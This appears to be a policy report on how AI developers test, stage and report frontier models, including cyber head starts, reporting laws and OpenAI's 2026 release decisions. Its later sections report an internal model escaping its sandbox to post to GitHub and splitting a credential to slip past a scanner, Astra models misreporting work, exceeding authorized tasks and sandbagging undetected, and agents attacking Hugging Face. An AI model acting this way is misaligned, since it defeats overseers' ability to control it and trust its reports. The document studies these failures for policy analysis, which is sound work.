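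*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) says the access was for defensive work on the participants' own software and on open-source software, though learning about risks may also have been one purpose of the project. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Such a head start is useful even if nobody learns anything new about the model's dangers.

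#### How long it should last

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask how long defenders should have a new model before attackers can use it. Attackers have to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. A new model speeds up both sides, but attackers have fewer steps.

The study estimates each side's chance of completing each step in a week. The averages below follow from those estimates. They apply to a single flaw and exclude attackers who work backward from a finished patch.

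| Who has which model | Weeks until attackers are ready | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If attackers and defenders get Mythos Preview at the same time, the attackers' average lead grows from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defenders have it, they ship the patch first. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the patch everywhere.

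The developer in the model chooses the head start that best balances the defenders' losses against the loss from delaying the public release. With two flaws to fix, the best head start is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and reduces the defenders' losses by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's exploitation of a flaw that nobody has patched. The delay causes a loss of 1.2 units.

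The finding that some head start helps is firmer than the 24-week figure. Landolt and colleagues varied their capability estimates at random for four successive model releases, and a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. But with one flaw instead of two, the best head start for Mythos Preview was only about 12 weeks. The capability estimates came from a language model, GPT-5.1, playing five kinds of security expert. The researchers had no data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum.

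The developer in this model also counts the defenders' losses in full. A real company that gave those losses less weight would choose a shorter head start, which Landolt and colleagues acknowledge might not be best for society. They leave out competition between developers, so attackers can't get a similar AI model from another company during the head start.

#### Combining a head start with liability

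Defenders may not make good use of the extra time. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker that both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank has to repair what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to get in. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank is liable for.

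Greater liability makes the bank repair more flaws, but an attacker that expects those repairs will hurry. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the reduction in expected harm, so holding the bank liable for only part of the damage may be best. A longer head start reduces this problem because the bank can make repairs before the attacker gets access. In the main version of the model, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But if wider access is very valuable, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better.

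Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching for flaws, a head start becomes the best policy in more situations but may not need to be longer.

The three models answer different questions:

| Model | Purpose of the limited release | What is chosen | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Learning how harmful the product is | Number of users, then release or withdrawal | Harm during the trial |
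| Landolt and colleagues | Letting defenders patch software first | Length of the head start | The developer's cost of delay |
| Gans | Letting a bank repair its software first | Length of the head start and the bank's liability | The value of wider access |

#### After Project Glasswing

The public got a version of the new model much sooner than 168 days after the project began. Anthropic released a slimmed-down version called Fable on June 9, about two months after announcing the project, according to *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable worldwide, and the government reversed its decision 18 days after that. Anthropic therefore did not fully control when the public could use the model. The partners may also have kept some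 advantage after June 9, since Fable was less capable than the model they had.

Anthropic's choice of partners left many defenders out. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* notes that independent researchers on bug bounty platforms, where companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities, did not receive access. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster Not New* argues that restricted access fails to keep capable models from attackers while denying them to defenders who weren't selected. The claim about attackers was weaker for Mythos Preview, because independent evaluations found it well ahead of the strongest public American and Chinese models. The claim about defenders is harder to answer, because a small company without early access has no head start and faces better-equipped attackers after the public release.

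Early access also does little for an organization that lacks the staff to fix what the model finds. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that current approaches offer no concrete strategy for turning access into stronger defenses where they are most needed.

### What selected users can reveal

A limited release can show what happens when people use a model for their own work. Mozilla's engineers, for example, learned how many real flaws the model could find in a large, well-maintained program, which a score on prepared tasks could only suggest. Users also bring tools and data that testers don't have, and they quickly notice when safeguards block legitimate requests.

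A limited release may also help catch models that behave well only when they detect a test, because its tasks are real. A model that could tell it was in a limited release might still behave well until the full release.

A limited release to selected users is a poor way to detect deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to use the model for an attack. A release to 1,000 people chosen at random would have less than a 10% chance of including such a user, and the chance is even lower if the developer picks organizations it trusts. A developer worried about misuse therefore still needs red-teamers, who can imitate an attacker before release.

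Even a limited release seems to require a report in California. Such a release can also make a problem harder to hide, since users may notice it themselves.

#### Harm that cannot be undone

Guerreiro and colleagues find limited releases valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can reverse the release. If the developer can't reverse it, they say the regulator should allow a full release when the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid it otherwise. They get this result by leaving the second period out of their model, which is a little too strict, because even if early users could never lose access, what their use revealed might still persuade a developer not to give the model to anyone else.

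The larger problem is that some harm doesn't depend on the number of users. In the model, a trial with 1% of the population does 1% of the harm of a full release. But a single user who made a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help could cause a pandemic, and withdrawing the system afterward would not stop it. Withdrawal also would not stop a thief who had already copied the system's weights from a partner that held them.

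In the payoff example, the limited release had an expected loss of 0.3 million because only 2% of users had access. If those users were enough to cause the whole loss whenever the model was dangerous, the expected loss would be 15 million, which is more than the 11.95 million the information is worth, even before the developer pays for the trial.

Limited releases are therefore better for finding software flaws, which defenders can patch, than for learning whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. To test for that risk, a developer can give biologists a version that doesn't refuse and watch how far they get under supervision, without giving that version to customers. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent.

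## How much testing developers do and what their reports show

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly hold developers to the tests they have promised to run in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which publishes a log of changes to its framework, has made its promises less specific over time.

### The rules developers set themselves

The table is based on the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "Effective compute" counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

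| Version | When a full assessment is due | How hard Anthropic must look |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of later improvements | Spend 1% of compute on elicitation |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of later improvements | Match the effort expected of attackers |
| July 2026 | In a report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any "significantly more capable" model | Put in "significant effort" |

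Anthropic lengthened the interval because it found that a three-month interval pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their tests. Anthropic (2026) still publishes the October 2024 review of the policy's first year, which describes this problem. The most recent evaluations at that time had finished three days late, which gave testers time to improve their elicitation. Even so, some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

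The looser wording on effort is harder to defend. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could check whether the company had spent 1% of its compute on elicitation, but would struggle to prove that its effort wasn't "significant". The October 2024 changes came more than a year before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalty for broken promises can't explain them.

Anthropic's current policy doesn't automatically require a full assessment for each new release. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, and a more thorough Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. Between these reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed. It can also analyze similar models as a group if it justifies doing so.

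Anthropic can rely on an older model's test results for a new model, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8, if it decides the two are similar enough. It needs at least some test results from the new model to make that decision.

#### Starting with a cheap screen

OpenAI's current rules are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Before releasing a model covered by the framework, OpenAI first runs a set of "scalable evaluations", which take few enough resources to run on every model. It decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a danger threshold.

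A low score can help rule out the danger, but a high score doesn't prove it. OpenAI therefore also considers more expensive evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and long evaluations by outside organizations, before making a "holistic judgment". When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the more rigorous "deep dives" as less frequent.

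Running a cheap screening test first can leave a developer better off. In the payoff example, with a 5% prior, the full test costs 5 million and leaves the developer 6.95 million better off. Suppose a screen costs 0.5 million and flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. If the developer runs the full test only on flagged models, it needs that test about a third of the time. If the two tests' errors are also unrelated, the developer's gain rises to 10.3 million, while its chance of releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards rises only from 1% to 1.4%.

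This depends on the screen rarely missing a dangerous model. If weak elicitation caused the screen to catch only half of dangerous models, the chance of releasing one without strong safeguards would be 3%. The developer would be only 4.5 million better off, which is less than it would gain by running the full test every time.

OpenAI tests for some dangers more than others. It is still developing a way to assess harmful manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the EU code, which normally requires outside evaluators to test for manipulation too. OpenAI also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

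#### Which promises the law enforces

Anthropic and OpenAI separate their best-known safety policies from the documents they use to comply with the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law.

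SB 53 binds developers only to the frameworks they publish under it, so OpenAI might face no penalty for skipping a test promised only in its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework may also change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising it after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

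#### Testing before internal use

Developers have mostly tied their tests to public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticized several frameworks for this, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before release, a thief could steal a model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals inside the company. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

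The attack on Hugging Face 18 months later supports METR's concern. But OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an evaluation, so the earlier testing METR recommended would not have prevented it without better containment.

Both companies' rules now cover some internal use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models in some cases, because they might evade oversight.

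### How much time testers have

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarized the report. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described similar complaints from testers elsewhere in the industry. Neither article names the people who made the most direct claims about testing time.

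| Claim | Who made it | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting testing time to days is "reckless" | An unnamed tester, April 2025 | OpenAI said it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and tests of near-final models |
| OpenAI no longer tests rigorously for risks such as biological weapons | Unnamed researchers at OpenAI, April 2025 | The same |
| Some testers have days instead of weeks | Unnamed testers, July 2026 | None reported |
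| Short testing periods and limited access arise because developers grant access voluntarily | Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, July 2026 | None reported |
| A harder cyber test would require buying information on secret software flaws | Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, July 2026 | An unnamed developer told him that its model could find new flaws on the open internet |

The claim about biological weapons is hard to reconcile with the seven biology evaluations OpenAI listed for ChatGPT agent three months later. The researchers may have meant particular models, or OpenAI may have increased its testing after the report.

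The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate how much testing has declined. Developers now release models more often, and testers can reuse tasks and software from earlier models. A week of automated testing can cover more tasks than a week of testing by hand, which seems to be part of OpenAI's defense. But automation helps less when testers have to learn how a new model behaves or human experts have to judge its advice.

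SecureBio had access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for almost three weeks, but to the launch candidates for only the last week. A tester in that position could accurately report "weeks" of access to the model or "days" with the launch candidates.

These accounts suggest that some outside testers have probably had too little time. They don't show how much testing developers do overall, because a developer's staff may start weeks before outsiders get access. The EU code's example of 20 business days is a useful comparison, but neither news report gives the number of projects that got less time.

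#### Shared connections and expensive tests

Limited access to a model can also restrict testing, even when testers have time left. According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a limit on the number of requests prevents them from running large evaluations before release.

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, each attempt takes 100 requests to the model, and the testers want ten attempts at each task, for a total of 200,000 requests. With a limit of 1,000 requests an hour, the test takes more than eight days running nonstop. If three organizations share that limit equally and run similar tests, each needs 25 days. A tester with one week would have to drop most of the tasks or make only two or three attempts at each, which would make rare successes easy to miss.

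Harder tests also cost more to build. Someone asked Canal's company for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

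The unnamed developer's alternative, having the model look for new flaws on the open internet, would be cheaper, but it could involve probing systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. Cyber tests have already harmed outsiders in this way.

Developers learn less from their tests when models score near the maximum and no harder test is available. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco's AI division, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The models may instead have become that capable. In either case, testers can't use the benchmark to measure further improvement.

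### What outside testers can see and publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company works with outside testers. For GPT-5, it gave testers early versions of the model and some of its own results. Organizations working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model both with and without safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

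OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its tests rather than run their own. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organizations other than the large developers have the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. It changed its procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewing tests takes fewer resources than repeating them, but the reviewers depended on OpenAI for their evidence.

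OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Testers may still worry about losing access to the next model if they criticize the current one. Chan told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side".

OpenAI also has some control over what testers publish. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, though one term lets researchers publish results from a generally available version. Developers rarely release versions without safeguards, so OpenAI has the most control over findings about what its models can do when they don't refuse.

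OpenAI doesn't block every unwelcome finding. SecureBio, for example, published its finding that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has stopped other testers from publishing similar results.

Other developers have this problem too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers usually grant deeper access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They say developers can "substantially influence" the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they know these arrangements well, but their organizations could also gain from the audits they recommend.

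### What the published reports contain

The three most detailed studies of what developers publish about their tests came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they describe earlier models.

#### Tests with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety reports of six developers to see whether each had tested its models both with and without safeguards.

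| Developer and model | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief test of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

The missing tests could matter a great deal. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, so they could easily remove its safeguards. Results from the safeguarded version were therefore weak evidence of what those customers could do with the model. Bowen and colleagues also found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because they could not get access to other versions.

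This position paper includes a short survey and doesn't describe a formal scoring method. Practice has since changed, at least at OpenAI, which gave outside testers both kinds of model for GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

#### Three reports and the STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to three reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the developers to respond.

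Together, the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the developers left out different things, and no report came close to 16 for any single test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for a test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

| Information reported | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
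|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeled confidence intervals for that test | No | No | Yes |
| Example questions from any benchmark | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Specific results that would disprove the conclusions | No | No | No |

Small choices in how a test is run can change what readers conclude. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio later used its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but readers would have needed to know that the easier version might not show progress.

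Comparing a model with humans can also change how its results look. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Google models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the others. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini on the virology test because the experts took the harder version.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed, so the average developer probably disclosed less. The developers wrote the reports before STREAM existed. McCaslin helped create that standard. The study measures how well developers described their tests, not how good the tests were. It also leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people.

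#### Whether the results support the conclusions

A developer can describe a test well without explaining why the result means its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025) made this criticism of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats. Yet o3 had nearly reached the maximum useful score on one of its four biology tests, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model was still below the threshold, or which results would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind's reported cybersecurity scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it didn't give its thresholds. Anthropic gave thresholds for many biology tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

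The developers may still have been right. A model can answer experts' questions without being much use to a novice in a laboratory, as the experts who tried ChatGPT agent found. But a developer that relies on this argument should make it in the report, so that others can judge it.

Stein-Perlman also argues that developers underestimate their models because of weak elicitation, and gives these examples:

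| Test | Developer's first score | Score with different elicitation or scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| One set of cyber tests, Meta model | 5% | 100% (other researchers) |
| AI research tasks, Google DeepMind model | About 0.15 with one attempt | About 0.72 with several attempts |

These gaps are large, but Stein-Perlman says the examples are "cherry-picked", so they can't show how common the problem is. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even in the Meta case, Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous. The main criticism is that developers don't explain their conclusions, which doesn't depend on these examples and which anyone can check by reading the reports.

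Anthropic's later statements support part of this criticism. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely only on those assessments. Kaur's review of nine developer documents found only one harm rate with exact counts, which suggests that tests of safeguards have similar reporting problems.

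### What a report cannot show

#### Tests the developer did not run

Readers can sometimes spot a missing test by comparing a system card with the developer's framework or with earlier cards. This has been harder with Anthropic since October 2024, when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because readers no longer have a list to check. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that a fixed list could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often.

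Comparing a developer's system cards can reveal a change in its position. Stein-Perlman noticed that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described one biology benchmark as too easy for its results to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave scores on the benchmark and said they were below the threshold, but did not repeat the warning.

#### Tests the developer ran but left out

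A reader has even less chance of noticing a result that the developer left out. Suppose a developer runs three independent versions of the imperfect test and publishes only one result, choosing a null result if it has one. A dangerous model will give at least one null result 49% of the time, compared with 20% with a single test. With a 5% prior, a reader who doesn't know about the other tests will put the probability of danger at 1.2% after a null result, when it should be about 2.5%.

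Developers can report results selectively without intending to deceive. Staff may suspect that a software error caused a high score, repeat the test and publish only the second result. They may be right about the error, but readers need to know about both runs. OpenAI disclosed that it repeated a cyber test after GPT-5.3-Codex found an exposed password.

According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. Under the EU code, developers must give the AI Office all relevant results. Leaving one out would be a breach, but to detect it the AI Office would have to learn that the test had taken place.

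#### Effort the developer held back

A developer can also publish every result without showing how hard it tried to bring out the model's capabilities. If it reports the number of attempts, readers can adjust for a low number. Someone who knew that Google DeepMind's score of 0.15 came from single attempts could have guessed that more attempts would raise it, though probably not to 0.72. Readers would find it harder to estimate the effect of missing tools or prompts.

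Example questions and full details of elicitation would help outside experts judge this, but the reports in the STREAM comparison included neither. A developer may have good reasons not to publish them, since detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker, and published answers could end up in the training data of future models. The developer could still give them to a regulator or an outside reviewer, or publish one example with the dangerous details removed.

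Brundage and colleagues propose audits with four levels of assurance to deal with information that developers can't make public. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the second, auditors would see more internal information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say audits at the top two levels are not yet feasible.

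## Whether tests and reporting duties have changed developers' decisions

A system card can describe every test a developer ran without showing whether the results changed any decision. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed three cases in which it held back a model. It restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber features after finding a dangerous capability. It shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior in tests. It also paused staff access to an internal model after failures that existing tests had missed.

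### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The test results were only a few days old, which is good evidence that they prompted the pause.

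By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

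Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI had skipped proving that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out real attacks, but for Astra it had evidence from real software.

In response to the Critical finding, OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before release and restricted some uses, but it still began the release four weeks after first raising the possibility of such a finding. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It began releasing the model to selected organizations on September 3, and its launch announcement promised paying ChatGPT users access within days.

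The attack on Hugging Face in July could also explain some of the delay. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack, and held back a large training run for future versions until August 28. In August, OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". This security work might have slowed Astra's development even if the cyber scores had been unremarkable.

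OpenAI also had a commercial reason to restrict the features. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. A Critical rating advertises the model's skill to those customers, and selective access could make the model more valuable to them. This motive explains the safeguards on the general product less well, because OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

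#### What the behavior tests found

OpenAI reported separately on how Astra tends to behave. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Other results were less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

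OpenAI released Astra anyway. The company pointed out that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. This argument is reasonable but assumes the model behaves the same way outside tests. Thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without showing it in its reasoning. If so, its perfect record in the attack test is weaker evidence than it seems.

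### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The model also went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

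The model also wrote better and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. A model that pushes past obstacles to finish a task may also push past limits. Jain described the balance as difficult to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

These findings concerned the model's behavior, and the press reports mention no new dangerous capability. The reports rely heavily on the same Wall Street Journal interview, so their agreement adds little evidence. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report did not name the evaluations.

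OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. OpenAI had also just halted training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, though the company described that as a separate case. An agent that misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI might have shelved this one for commercial reasons alone.

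OpenAI also gave up relatively little by shelving the model. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, and OpenAI hoped to use the same underlying model for later versions. A test is more likely to change a decision when the developer has an acceptable alternative, as OpenAI did here.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to the system card, quoted by thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model's problem may have been milder, but OpenAI's public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 includes no score that would let outsiders check.

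The commercial situation had also changed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money. A second cancellation might have hurt OpenAI's business more than the first.

### The internal model whose failures tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI says that during limited internal use, the model behaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

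In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest rules required submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one, and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

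In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. It openly wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look harmless to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

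OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

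This case is evidence that discovering a problem can change a developer's decision. It is also evidence that pre-release tests are not enough on their own, since the existing tests had missed the problem. OpenAI said the experience supported its policy of releasing models gradually. The details support that conclusion, because staff use revealed behavior that tests of shorter tasks would probably miss, though the conclusion also suits a company that sells access to its models.

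OpenAI also had a business reason to stop the model. The GitHub post gave away a training method the model had discovered, and six later record-setting entries cited the post, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A company would want to stop an agent from publishing its research even if the agent posed no danger to anyone else.

### Why three cases do not give a rate

The three cases can't show how often test results change decisions, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many worrying results it had. The public record could look the same whether OpenAI held back three of four models that raised serious concerns in testing (75%) or three of 30 (10%).

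The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. All three come from one company within ten weeks, while it was under scrutiny for an attack by its own agents. A developer has more reason to announce that it shelved a model, which can earn it a reputation for caution, than to announce that it overrode a warning.

Reporting laws don't solve this problem, because the main reports are due at release and a developer may never file one for a model it shelves. Regulators that relied on those reports would miss many of the models that developers held back.

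Testing can improve a model without leaving any record, because staff who know that the model must pass a test may fix a problem before the test can produce a bad result. In other cases, the developer cites a test result as the reason for a delay it would have made anyway.

To estimate how often test results change release decisions, a developer would have to write down its release plan for every model before seeing the results, then record the results and its final decision. The records would have to include models it never released. An outside auditor could then count how often the plan changed after a test flagged a dangerous capability and how often it changed after tests found none. The auditor would need the second count for comparison because plans also change for reasons unrelated to tests.

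### Reports before and after the laws took effect

In the spring of 2025, before the EU's rules or SB 53 applied, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A large developer that did either in California today could face a penalty under SB 53 if the model exceeded the law's computing threshold.

At least some more recent reports have come out on time. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra system card September 3, the day the release began, and published the GPT-6.2 Astra card on launch day. But it had also published detailed cards before SB 53 took effect, including one for ChatGPT agent, so these examples can't show that the law made a difference.

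The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that existing system cards can satisfy SB 53's transparency duty. The law might therefore change nothing for a developer that already publishes good reports, but it might stop another from publishing its reports late or failing to publish them.

Reporting on time also doesn't mean that the developer tested more. A developer could avoid a late report by starting its tests earlier, postponing the launch, or cutting the tests that take longest.

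#### A complaint about missing risk levels

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a report by Fortune. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

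The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which uses different categories. OpenAI said the governance framework explains how those practices align with legal requirements.

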